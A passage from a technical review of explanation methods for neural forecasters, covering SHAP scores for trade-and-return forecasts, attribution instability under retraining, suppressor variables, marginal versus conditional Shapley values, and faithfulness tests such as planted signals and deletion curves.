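| Buy | up or down | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sell | zero | −3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Sell | up or down | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

After a buy that moved the price, the return's score is −0.5 because the forecast is +1, below the average of +2 for forecasts after a buy. Buys that move the price usually raise it, and sells that move it usually lower it. Most positive returns in the chart would therefore score −0.5 and most negative returns +0.5, as in a series that reverses. But the model never forecasts a move in the opposite direction to the last trade, and replacing a rise with an equal fall would not change any forecast.

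Windows in which the price moved against the last trade, such as a fall after a buy, can separate the two readings. Such a fall should raise the forecast if the network predicts reversal, but lower it, as a rise would, if only the size of the move matters. For small-tick stocks, the return's average scores were roughly symmetric between rises and falls, which favours the reading that only size matters. For large-tick stocks, the scores were closer to linear in the return, negative after rises and positive after falls. Naviglio and Lillo interpret this as a stronger tendency of prices to revert.

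They also drew the same curves from actual outcomes instead of the network's forecasts, and found broadly the same shapes. The main mismatch was in the large-tick stocks, where the forecasts differed more between rises and falls than the outcomes did. The forecasts may therefore overstate the reversal in those stocks.

In the small-tick pattern, a positive last return, compared with a zero one, lowers the forecast after a buy but raises it after a sell. "Raising the last return lowers the forecast" is therefore too simple a description of the response function. The evidence for this pattern is fairly good but indirect. The grouped averages compare windows that also differ in their other lags, and DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values. Changing only the last return in real windows would test the pattern directly.

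### A formula with six constants

Naviglio and Lillo then wrote the pattern as a formula that uses only the last trade and the last return:

forecast return = α + A tanh(βv) + s × [C − B tanh(λ|r|)]

Here v is the last signed volume, r is the last return, and s is +1 after a buy and −1 after a sell. The first tanh term pushes the forecast in the direction of the last trade and levels off for large trades. The term in brackets adds C in the same direction if the price did not move, and subtracts up to B as the price move gets larger. A second formula of the same form, with its own six constants, forecasts signed volume. Naviglio and Lillo fitted the constants to the outcomes in the training half.

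The table shows R² for returns in the test half.

| Stock | Linear model, 20 lags | Network, 20 lags | Formula, 1 lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.093 |
| Intel | 0.081 | 0.122 | 0.107 |
| Cisco | 0.076 | 0.098 | 0.116 |
| Comcast | 0.060 | 0.086 | 0.102 |
| Pfizer | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.085 |
| Amazon | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Apple | 0.064 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Gilead | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
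| Tesla | 0.043 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Nvidia | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Average | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.085 |

The formula beat the linear model on all ten stocks and the network on seven. For signed volume, it again beat the linear model on all ten, beat the network on seven, and tied with the network on Tesla. Its average R² was 0.092, compared with 0.071 for the network. Naviglio and Lillo extended the formula to 20 lags, keeping its shape and letting its strength fade with each lag. This hardly changed the accuracy for returns, but it raised the average R² for signed volume to 0.099 and put the formula ahead of the network on every stock.

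These results are good evidence that, in the data, the direction of the last trade tends to continue, though less so once the price has moved. A formula with so few constants has little room to fit noise. But the pattern and its test both come from a single month, and Naviglio and Lillo leave longer periods, more stocks and other market conditions to future work. To keep the formula simple, they also left out the difference between rises and falls, which is visible in the large-tick stocks.

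The individual terms are less reliable than the forecasts. Naviglio and Lillo required B to be larger than C, so that the bracket changes sign once the price move is large enough. They interpret this change as a switch from reinforcing the last trade to weakening or reversing its effect. But if β is large, A tanh(βv) is nearly A × s, and part of C can be moved into A with almost no change in the forecasts. For example, after a buy, A = 2, C = 1 and B = 2 give a forecast of about 3 if the price did not move and about 1 after a large move, ignoring α, and A = 3, C = 0 and B = 2 give the same forecasts. The bracket changes sign with the first set of values but is never positive with the second. A forecast with the opposite sign to the last trade could show a real reversal, but most of the network's averages do not have the opposite sign.

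### What the formula's accuracy says about the network

The formula's success is weaker evidence about the network, because Naviglio and Lillo fitted the formula to market outcomes rather than to the network's forecasts. On Pfizer, the formula's R² was more than twice the network's. A formula that exactly reproduced the network's forecasts would have had the same R² as the network, so the two must often have made different forecasts.

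Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn an explanation into a predictor by adding up the average score each input receives at its current value. They compare this predictor with the original model's outputs and, separately, with the true outcomes. Over 13 tabular datasets, predictors built from SHAP scores matched the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.80. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled each input's scores among its values, the R² fell to −0.42, which is worse than always predicting the model's average output.

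Comparing the predictors with actual outcomes revealed much less. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the SHAP predictors scored 0.895. A linear model fitted to the data without using any explanation method scored 0.883, higher than the predictors built from two other explanation methods. So a simple model can forecast outcomes well without describing the complex model it is supposed to summarise.

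The matching test for Naviglio and Lillo's formula would be its R² against the network's own forecasts on the test half, but they compared the formula and the network only by the general shape of their curves. Selbæk and Hammer's construction could not simply replace the formula, because it sums a separate curve for each input, and here the effect of the last return depends on the last trade.

*From interpretability to inference* (2019) proposes *Shapley regression*, which regresses the actual outcomes on the network's Shapley values to test whether each input's scores line up with what happened. A negative coefficient for the last return would suggest that the network had learned poorly from that input.

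It is also unclear how much the attributions helped. The curves drawn from raw outcomes already show that the last trade sets the direction and that a price move weakens it. Naviglio and Lillo argue that only the SHAP scores separate the contributions of the two inputs, but they did not compare their formula with one designed from the raw curves alone.

These results relate the network's inputs to its forecasts and do not describe its internal computation. Naviglio and Lillo write that the attributions give "access to the internal structure of the nonlinear predictor", but they did not look for units that carry either term of the formula, or intervene on any. The network's units and the formula both use tanh, but this is not evidence that the network computes the forecast the way the formula does.

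### From a regularity to a cause

Older studies, which did not use neural networks, support the regularity in the data. In *Linear models for the impact of order flow on prices I. Propagators*, Taranto, Bormetti and colleagues (2016) studied 50 heavily traded US stocks in early 2013 and separated trades that moved the price from those that did not. Only 8% of trades in Microsoft, then a large-tick stock, moved the price. After such a trade, the next trades tended to go in the opposite direction, while after other trades they tended to continue in the same direction. In Apple, a small-tick stock, 69% of trades moved the price, and later trades tended to continue in the same direction whether or not the price had moved.

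Tóth, Palit and colleagues (2011), in *Why is equity order flow so persistent?*, used London data that identified the broker behind each order. In AstraZeneca shares, brokers were about as likely to keep trading in the same direction after a trade of theirs that moved the price as after one that did not. Other brokers became slightly more likely to trade in the opposite direction after a trade that moved the price. The weakening that Naviglio and Lillo found could be a mixture of these two behaviours, which their forecaster could not separate because its inputs do not identify the traders. Tóth and colleagues suggest that after a price rise, some buyers may switch from buying immediately to posting offers to buy, which makes selling more attractive. They add that a satisfactory explanation is still far off.

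Tóth and colleagues attribute most of the persistence in trade direction over short periods to investors who split a large order into many small ones. One buy then predicts the next because both belong to the same plan, so an extra buy by someone else need not cause more buying.

In *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?* (2025), Naviglio, Bormetti and colleagues tested how well forecasters predict the effect of such an extra order. They fitted linear models to Amazon and Microsoft trades from June 2021, and a network with convolutional and LSTM layers to the Microsoft data. They then added a large buy order in small pieces and simulated the price. With real orders of this kind, the price rises quickly, then more slowly, and partly falls back once the order is complete. In the simulations, it rose in almost a straight line and barely fell back.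 The network failed to reproduce the real pattern even though it forecast returns fairly well, with an R² of about 0.13 on test data.

They attribute this to the models treating every added buy as a sign of more buying to come. When they stopped the added order from triggering further trades in the linear model, the peak price rise fell by about half, and the price partly fell back afterwards. Naviglio and Lillo cite this work as a reason for caution. The positive scores their network gives to past buying may be accurate for the next trade on average, but a trader who used them to predict the effect of an extra purchase would probably overestimate it.

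## Correlated time steps and weights the data cannot settle

Electricity demand is usually almost equal in neighbouring hours, so a forecaster can shift weight from one hour to the next with hardly any effect on its forecasts. The individual weights it learns in training, and therefore the signs of the attributions, depend partly on chance.

### Two sets of weights, one forecast

Suppose the values at lags 1 and 2 are both 10, and the baseline for each is 8. A forecaster with weights of 1.6 and −0.6 on these lags forecasts 10, and so does one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The attributions are 3.2 and −1.2 for the first forecaster and 1 and 1 for the second. Lag 2 therefore has a negative attribution in one forecaster and a positive attribution in the other, even though their forecasts are the same.

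Rewriting the formula shows what the data can determine:

w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ = (w₁ + w₂) × (y₁ + y₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂) × (y₁ − y₂)/2

If the two values are always equal, the last term is always zero, and only the sum of the weights affects the forecast. If the values are nearly equal, the data contain a little information about the difference between the weights, but noise can easily hide it.

The random starting weights can then determine the signs. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight of a linear layer in proportion to its input. Equal inputs therefore get equal changes, and the difference between their weights stays at its starting value. Suppose a layer has 24 equal inputs, its weights start at random values between −0.2 and 0.2, and training makes them sum to 1. Training adds about 0.04 to each weight on average, so about 40% of the weights end up negative. A penalty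 on large weights would remove this dependence on the starting values by favouring equal weights, but the penalty, not the data, would then determine the signs.

High correlation alone does not make the weights unreliable. For example, an hourly series might keep 0.99 of each deviation from its mean by the next hour and add independent noise. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of 0.99, and the best forecast puts no weight on lag 2. A two-lag linear forecaster fitted to 500 hours of this series will typically miss each weight by about 0.045 when forecasting one hour ahead, but by about 0.2 when forecasting 24 hours ahead. The error is larger because the outcome a day ahead contains 24 hours' noise, while the two inputs still differ by only about one hour's noise. The sign of the lag-2 weight is random at both horizons, but the weight is more likely to be large enough to see in a chart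 at the longer one.

The sum of the two scores is more reliable than either score alone. In the opening example, the sum is 2 for both forecasters, so an analyst who scores the two hours as one group gets the same result for both.

### How much retraining changes the scores

The most direct measurements of signs come from hospital data. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks and boosted trees five times each and compared the signs of individual patients' SHAP values. Sign agreement was 0.97 for the top input, 0.75 for the top five and 0.41 for all inputs in models that predict readmission, and 0.99, 0.86 and 0.58 in models that predict deterioration on the ward. Many of the lower-ranked inputs probably had scores close to zero, whose signs matter little. Two sets of random signs would agree half the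 time, so 0.41 suggests that the calculation compares more than two sets at once or counts zeros as disagreements.

Large reversals seem to be rarer. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) compared 100 models that differed only in their random seed, and repeated this on 100 splits of the data. In 79 splits, two to seven models had SHAP attributions that pointed the opposite way to the majority's. Their accuracy was almost the same as the majority's, at 98.64% compared with 98.73%. Boosted trees trained on random subsamples of the same data showed no such reversal.

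In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied the role of correlation, but they measured the order of importance, not signs. They trained 20 networks on breast-cancer data with 30 inputs. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 380 changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. Tumour perimeter and area, which have a correlation of 0.98, changed order 40% of the time. When they kept one network and only redrew KernelSHAP's baseline sample, 47 pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from retraining. Some of that instability may have come from changing the test data between runs, because fixing the test data for boosted trees cut unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

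They also simulated autoregressive series and trained boosted trees on the raw values and their rolling summaries. One raw value and its five-step rolling mean, which had a correlation of 0.996, swapped places in the importance ranking about half the time. In data from the lender Lending Club, correlated inputs never swapped places, because one input in each pair was clearly more important. Rankings are unstable in this way only when inputs are both correlated and similarly useful, as adjacent hours often are.

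Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models. This gives a more stable answer about what models of this type tend to learn from the data, but a grid operator who relies on one network needs that network's scores.

The evidence closest to forecasting comes from networks that classify electrocardiograms. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from networks that started from different random weights. The average correlation between maps ranged from 0.29 for Guided GradCAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

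In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) built pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of their training data or the units randomly switched off during training. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between the networks' top-ranked inputs the most, which fits the gradient-descent argument above. However, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than the SHAP estimator's random sampling on small datasets, but less on two larger ones. An analyst who sees a sign change should therefore first rerun the estimator on the same network.

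None of these studies measures how often retraining flips the sign of a neural forecaster's lag attributions, so it is unclear how often the negative bars in the electricity chart would turn positive.

### Inputs that cancel a disturbance

An input unrelated to the value being forecast can also have a stable, useful negative weight. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example, following Haufe and colleagues (2014). The target z is either +1 or −1. The input x₁ is z plus a disturbance, and x₂ is the disturbance alone. Since x₁ − x₂ = z, the best model gives x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ is independent of the target. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

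A suppressor can also arise within a single series. Suppose each hour's value, measured from its mean, is the sum of that hour's random shock and the previous hour's:

next value = u₀ + u₁, y₁ = u₁ + u₂, y₂ = u₂ + u₃

Lag 2 shares no shock with the next value, so the two are uncorrelated. But it shares u₂ with lag 1, and u₂ is a disturbance there because it has no part in the next value. Subtracting some of y₂ removes part of this disturbance, and the best two-lag forecast is

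forecast = ⅔y₁ − ⅓y₂

If the values at lags 1 and 2 are both 6 above the baseline, their scores are +4 and −2. The negative score means that raising the value at lag 2 lowers the forecast, even though high values in the data do not tend to be followed by low ones two hours later. Including lag 2 still reduces the forecaster's error. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 1.33 with both lags and 1.5 with lag 1 alone.

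Wilming and colleagues calculate the scores for a more general case, in which both inputs contain correlated noise. The suppressor's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative input's weight, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative input and the suppressor. With c = 0.9 and s₁ = 2.5 × s₂, the suppressor's weight is −2.25 times the informative input's. Marginal and conditional Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME all give the suppressor a nonzero score. The published formula for integrated gradients wrongly squares the inputs, but the correct score for a linear model, weight × (input − baseline), is also nonzero.

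Several methods that use the correlations in the data give the suppressor a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues proposed one that replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the two-shock series, this gives 1 for lag 1 and 0 for lag 2. An analyst can also check for suppressors by plotting each lag's correlation with the next value beside the attribution chart. A large average score magnitude at a lag with almost no correlation suggests a suppressor, though a nonlinear effect could produce the same combination.

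*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), from the same line of research, repeats this argument and adds that someone who follows an explanation may change a suppressor, which would alter the model's output but not the real-world target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found that many popular methods perform poorly on simulated data with suppressors.

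Whether a nonzero score for a suppressor is an error depends on what the score is meant to describe. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. This definition suits questions about the data-generating process, but for questions about the response function, a score of zero would be misleading because a faulty reading at lag 2 would spoil the forecast.

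### Windows that never occur

Correlation also means that many combinations of inputs never occur, but attribution methods may still run the forecaster on them. Computing marginal Shapley values, for example, mixes hours from different windows, so demand might jump from a winter evening's level to a summer night's and back within three hours. Researchers call such inputs "off-manifold" or "out of distribution".

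Evaluating a linear forecaster on windows that never occur does no harm, because its weights are the same everywhere. For a neural network, the attribution scores can depend on behaviour that training never tested. Suppose a network repeats the last value (lag 1) as its forecast whenever the last two values are within 10 of each other, as they always are in the data. On two windows that never occur, its forecasts are arbitrary: 60 when lag 1 is 120 and lag 2 is 80, and 150 when lag 1 is 80 and lag 2 is 120. We want to explain its forecast for a window in which both values are 120, using a baseline in which both are 80. Switching lag 1 from its baseline to its actual value changes the forecast from 80 to 60 if lag 2 is still at its baseline, and from 150 to 120 if lag 2 has already switched. The Shapley value of lag 1 is the average of these changes, −25, and lag 2 gets +65, even though the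 network simply repeats lag 1 on every window that can occur.

Integrated gradients give 40 and 0 here, because the straight line from the baseline to the actual window passes only through windows with two equal values. They can still suffer from the problem, because a gradient measures the effect of changing one value while its neighbours stay fixed, and in a very smooth series even a small change of this kind may never occur.

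The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues use a similar freedom in how a model behaves away from the actual input. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) shows that two classifiers can make the same predictions and still have different gradients. This result matters less for forecasters, because a classifier's prediction is only a category, while a forecaster's prediction is the number whose gradient is taken. If two forecasters agree on every window close to a given one, their gradients at that window are equal. The gradients can differ only if the forecasters disagree on some nearby windows, and the data may never contain those windows.

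### A proposal to score only what the data can show

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July 2026, argues that behaviour on impossible windows should not count at all. It sets two conditions for attributions:

- On-manifold evaluation: two forecasters that agree on all the data that can occur must get the same attributions.
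- Conditional separation: an input must score zero if it gives no further information about the forecast once the other inputs are known.

The preprint tests these conditions on three forecasters with two lags:

f₁ = βy₁

f₂ = βy₁ + γy₂

f₃ = βy₁ + γ(y₁ − δy₂)

For f₁ and f₂, the latest value is δ times the previous one plus noise. For f₃, there is no noise, so y₁ = δy₂ exactly. The bracket is then always zero, and f₃ gives the same forecasts as f₁ on all real data. According to the preprint, lag 2 should therefore score zero under f₁ and f₃, and more than zero under f₂.

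The table combines the preprint's results for lag 2. The scores measure only magnitude. ShapTime is another Shapley-based method for time series, TS-MULE fits simple local models to altered series, and saliency is the plain gradient.

| Method | f₁ (should be zero) | f₂ (should be above zero) | f₃ (should be zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
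| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These results contradict a figure caption in the preprint, which says that a marginal score gives lag 2 the same value under f₁ and f₂ and so cannot separate them. All eight of the Shapley, gradient and local-model methods score lag 2 higher under f₂, and six of them give it 0.00 under f₁. The appendix derives equal scores only for a score that averages the forecast given lag 2 alone, and only when γ = −2βδ. KernelSHAP does not compute scores this way. The preprint also states a theorem that SHAP, with either marginal or conditional averages, gives lag 2 a nonzero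 score in a model like f₁. This is true of conditional averages, but with marginal averages an input that the model does not use always scores zero.

f₃ is the one function that all eight of these methods get wrong. WinIT, Dynamask and FIT get it right, and the preprint describes them as the most promising starting point. But WinIT and FIT also give lag 2 a score of zero under f₂, where it matters, perhaps partly because both methods compare predicted probability distributions and f₂ returns a single number. Their zeros under f₁ and f₃ are therefore weak evidence in their favour. Dynamask detects lag 2 under f₂, but with a score of only 0.01, the same score that counts as a false alarm for TS-MULE under f₁.

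### Is the score on f₃ an error?

With β = 1, δ = 1 and γ = 0.6, f₃ is

y₁ + 0.6(y₁ − y₂) = 1.6y₁ − 0.6y₂

which is the forecaster with unequal weights from the start of this section. When both values are 10, f₃ and f₁ both forecast 10. If a meter fault then changes the recorded value at lag 2 to 20, f₁ still forecasts 10 but f₃ forecasts 4. The forecaster f₃ does use lag 2, and someone who has to plan for faulty meters would want the score to show it.

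The preprint's own proposed check for explanations on real data supports this objection. If an explanation assigns no direct influence to an input, changing that input while holding the rest of the window fixed should not change the forecast. Under f₃, changing lag 2 this way does change the forecast, so a score of zero, which is correct by the preprint's standard, would fail the check.

The two conditions also cause problems when inputs determine each other exactly. If the last two values are always equal, a forecaster that reads only lag 1 and a forecaster that reads only lag 2 agree on all real data. On-manifold evaluation then requires both forecasters to get the same attributions, so we cannot tell from the scores which lag a forecaster reads. Conditional separation requires lag 2 to score zero because lag 1 already determines the forecast, and requires lag 1 to score zero because lag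 2 determines it too. Completeness then fails, because the forecast varies from window to window while both inputs score zero.

If noise makes y₁ differ even slightly from δy₂, f₃ is a special case of f₂, and lag 2 must now get a nonzero score. The same formula then needs a different explanation, even though its forecasts on real data have hardly changed.

Without noise, the data contain no information about γ, so its learned value depends on the random seed used to initialize training. Someone who wants to learn about electricity demand should therefore still not draw conclusions from the score on f₃. The preprint's argument is sound for claims about what the data support, but it doesn't show that the score describes f₃ incorrectly.

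### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues treat this as a choice between attributions that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". They recommend marginal Shapley values to explain the model and conditional ones to explain the data, and test each on a task meant to represent its purpose.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" tests fidelity to the model with a logistic regression trained to predict default on Lending Club loans. It ranks each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and resets up to ten of them, one at a time, to the average. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because the model is linear before its output is converted to a probability, and resetting an input to its average removes exactly that input's marginal Shapley value from the linear output.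 The test therefore illustrates what marginal values measure more than it shows that they are better.

To test what attributions reveal about the data, Chen and colleagues used real gene-activity measurements to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a linear model that keeps only a few inputs. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread credit to genes correlated with the ones the model had kept. But marginal values also recovered more genes when the researchers switched to a model whose training penalty spreads weight across correlated inputs. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the forecaster instead of the attribution method.

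### What conditional Shapley values gain and lose

The opening example shows the trade-off. Both values are 10, and each input has a mean of 8. Each cell of the table gives the scores of lags 1 and 2, assuming the inputs are normally distributed with equal variances.

| Weights on lags 1 and 2 | Marginal | Conditional, correlation 0.5 | Conditional, correlation 0.9 | Conditional, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
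| 1.6, −0.6 | 3.2, −1.2 | 2.1, −0.1 | 1.22, 0.78 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

As the correlation rises, the three forecasters' conditional scores converge. Retraining that moves weight between two hours with nearly equal values then changes the scores little. The calculation also uses only combinations of values that can occur. With a correlation of 1, conditional Shapley values meet the preprint's first condition exactly, because forecasters that agree on all real data get the same scores.

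The drawback is that the scores no longer reflect the individual weights. At a correlation of 0.9, lag 2 scores +0.78 in a forecaster that gives it a weight of −0.6, and +0.9 in a forecaster that doesn't use it. The second case violates the preprint's condition of conditional separation. A positive score therefore doesn't show that raising the value would raise the forecast, or even that the forecaster uses the value.

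Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it in the explanation, it received credit and the actual inputs received less. The scores therefore depend on which variables the analyst includes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that researchers disagree about whether crediting such indirect influence is a fault. Doing so can help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute such as sex, even if the attribute itself is not an input.

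Conditional values also give suppressors nonzero scores. In the two-shock series, where neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, the marginal scores of +4 and −2 become +2.5 and −0.5 if the shocks are normally distributed. The score at lag 2 is closer to zero but still negative, although lag 2 has no correlation with the next value.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value to explain both the model and the dependence between its inputs. A simpler step is to report marginal and conditional scores side by side. If lag 2 scores 0 by the marginal method and +0.9 by the conditional one, all of the +0.9 comes from its correlation with lag 1.

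Conditional scores are also harder to compute, because they require a model of how the absent hours depend on the present ones. If that model is wrong, the scores are wrong too. Even for linear forecasters with normally distributed inputs, each additional input more than doubles the computing time of Chen and colleagues' exact method, although most of this computation is needed only once for all windows. SHAPformer, the transformer of Hertel and colleagues, needs no separate model because it is trained to forecast with some days missing. Its scores therefore reflect correlations in the data as well as the forecaster's response to each day.

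## Tests of whether attributions match the forecaster's behaviour

Researchers call an attribution faithful if it agrees with what the model does. They measure this agreement in several ways, which Sarpong and Commey point out are not equivalent. One simple check is whether the scores sum to the forecast minus the baseline forecast. Any method with completeness passes this check automatically, so passing doesn't show whether the individual scores are right. Researchers can learn more by planting a signal in artificial data, using a forecaster whose correct scores are known, or removing inputs in order of their scores. Most of these tests check which inputs matter but don't check whether the scores have the right signs.

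### Planted signals

In a planted-signal test, the researcher generates random series and adds a signal at chosen positions, so that only those positions help predict the outcome. The researcher then trains a network on the series and checks whether the largest attribution scores fall on the planted positions.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 classification datasets of this kind, with 50 variables over 50 time steps in each example. The signal was usually a constant, added to some of the values in one class and subtracted from them in the other. The attribution methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every variable at those steps, even in networks that classified more than 95% of examples correctly. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of attribution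 method. This confusion between variables can occur only in forecasters with more than one input variable, such as those that also receive temperature or prices.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that generates such tests for classifiers and records the planted positions as a mask of ones and zeros. The mask shows where the signal is but not whether it should raise or lower the output. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) applies the same idea to forecasting. In its benchmark, a forecaster receives 96 steps of four variables and predicts the next 24. The generator plants short pulses and longer ramps, each with a random sign, along with decoys that don't count as part of the signal. The random signs would allow a test of direction, but the benchmark only measures how well the attribution scores locate the signal.

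*Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (2025) trains a forecaster on artificial series with known coefficients and tests whether the forecaster recovers the right source series, lags and signs. However, this forecaster produces its own coefficients by design, so the test does not cover attributions computed afterwards for an ordinary network.

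A network need not use every signal planted in the data. If two planted positions carry the same information, the network may rely on only one, and an attribution that correctly describes the network's response function would then fail the test. Jang and colleagues make this objection to planted-signal tests in general.

### Planted lags in TempShap

TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues, computes a Shapley value for each variable at each input time step, separately for each step of the forecast. The values measure contributions to the negative squared error, so their signs show whether an input made the forecast more or less accurate, not whether it raised or lowered the forecast.

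Zhao and colleagues trained an LSTM on artificial windows of 24 steps and eight variables. One variable mattered only at lags 13 to 16, and another only at lags 5 to 8. For each variable, they calculated the centre of its TempShap scores, which is the average lag weighted by absolute score. The centres were 14.3 and 7.0, compared with true values of 14.5 and 6.5. TempShap also ranked these two variables above the other six. In another test, the planted influence shrank by 15% with each further forecast step, and the scores showed this decline too.

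A harder version of the test used narrower bands, with true centres at lags 15 and 7. TempShap estimated the centres at 14.6 and 7.6. PAX-TS, which measures how the forecast responds to small local changes in the series, estimated 14.6 and 8.8. GroupSegment-SHAP, which produced the S&P 500 scores that Kim and Park interpreted as warning signs, estimated 11.0 and 12.5, reversing their order. It scores groups of variables over stretches of time, and here the groups could not separate the two signals. This is a reason for caution about the exact days it highlights in real data.

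On real data, Zhao and colleagues checked whether particular architectures tend to rely on recent values. They trained an LSTM, a small transformer and the linear model DLinear on weather, electrical-transformer oil temperature and exchange rates. Attribution scores spread evenly over the 24 lags would have their centre at lag 12.5. The nine centres, one for each model and dataset, lay between 9.7 and 12.6. The LSTM had the most recent centre on the weather and exchange-rate data, and the transformer on the oil-temperature data, so no architecture was consistently the most focused on recent steps. Each centre comes from a single training run. It also averages over 24 forecast steps, which could hide a strong focus on lag 1 in the first step.

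These results concern only the location of the attributions. Replacing the error payoff with the forecast itself moved the centres by at most 0.3 steps, but the centres are calculated from absolute scores, so this does not establish that the signs agree.

### Forecasters with a known exact answer

Another approach uses a forecaster simple enough that a formula gives the correct scores. The researcher compares each score from the attribution method with the formula's value. This tests a claim about the response function, and it can test the signs of the scores as well as their sizes. "Correct" means correct by the method's own definition, so a score that passes is still a contribution relative to a baseline, not an effect.

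Zhao and colleagues ran this test on DLinear, using the forecast as the payoff. The exact Shapley value of each cell is then the cell's weight times the difference between its value and its baseline. On all three real datasets, the estimated scores, including their signs, had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact ones. A variant that considers only subsets of closely related cells had correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

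This is good evidence that the program computes what it should, but the test is easy to pass. With a linear forecaster, a single random ordering of the inputs gives the exact answer, and the simpler method of leaving one input out would pass too. The result therefore provides little evidence about the LSTM or the transformer.

When the payoff is squared error, one random order of the inputs and its reverse are enough to compute a linear forecaster's Shapley values exactly. Its squared error has no terms that involve more than two inputs. Each input in a pair comes second in one of the two orders, so averaging the orders splits the pair's term equally, as the Shapley value requires. This shortcut does not work for neural networks. With 32 pairs of orders, the scores for the LSTMs and transformers typically differed from those of a longer run by 1% to 5%, but the exchange-rate transformer's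 differed by 36%.

Inputs that the forecaster ignores also provide a test, because any score that describes the response function must be zero for them. In *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, ShapTime failed this test on the two-lag forecasters, while KernelSHAP and integrated gradients passed.

The known answer can also come from the system being forecast. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic behaviour, a short time ahead from its current state. The forecasts had an R² of 0.9999. They used the equations to derive how the true future state responds to each input, and to derive separate references for attribution methods that use a baseline. They then compared the network's signed explanations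 with these references.

The explanations could be furthest from the physics where the forecasts were best. For plain gradients, the method is unlikely to be at fault, because a gradient gives the network's local response exactly. The mismatch means the network responds to small changes differently from the real system, even though it forecasts almost perfectly. This tests claims about the data-generating process, and is possible only because the equations are known. The inputs are three variables at one moment, so the test does not cover scores spread over many lags.

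### Deleting and inserting inputs

Most forecasters have neither a planted signal nor a formula for the correct scores. Researchers then usually test the ranking of the inputs:

1. Compute the scores for a window and rank the inputs.
2. Replace the top-ranked inputs with baseline values and run the forecaster again.
3. Continue down the ranking and plot how far the forecast has moved after each replacement.
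4. Repeat with the inputs in random order and compare the two curves.

If the ranking is good, its curve rises faster than the random one. The insertion test instead starts with a window of baseline values, restores the inputs from the highest-ranked down, and measures how quickly the forecast approaches the original.

Both tests evaluate the response function on windows in which some values have been replaced, and these windows may be unlike any in the data. The tests usually measure the size of the change and ignore its direction. If the ranking uses absolute scores, a method could therefore get every sign wrong and still pass.

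*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) applied both tests to a convolutional network that forecasts grocery sales. The network uses 90 days of sales and promotions to predict the next 16 days and covers 174,685 combinations of store and item. On 30 randomly chosen series, the average gap between the ranked and random curves was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion. Both gaps were statistically significant and remained so when Kechyn drew the baseline sample with five different random seeds.

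The results varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the ranking did no better than random order on about one series in five for deletion and one in four for insertion. Kechyn claims faithfulness only for the series as a group, not for each one. Beating random order is also a weak test, because a simple rule, such as ranking days by how far their sales are from the baseline, might do it too.

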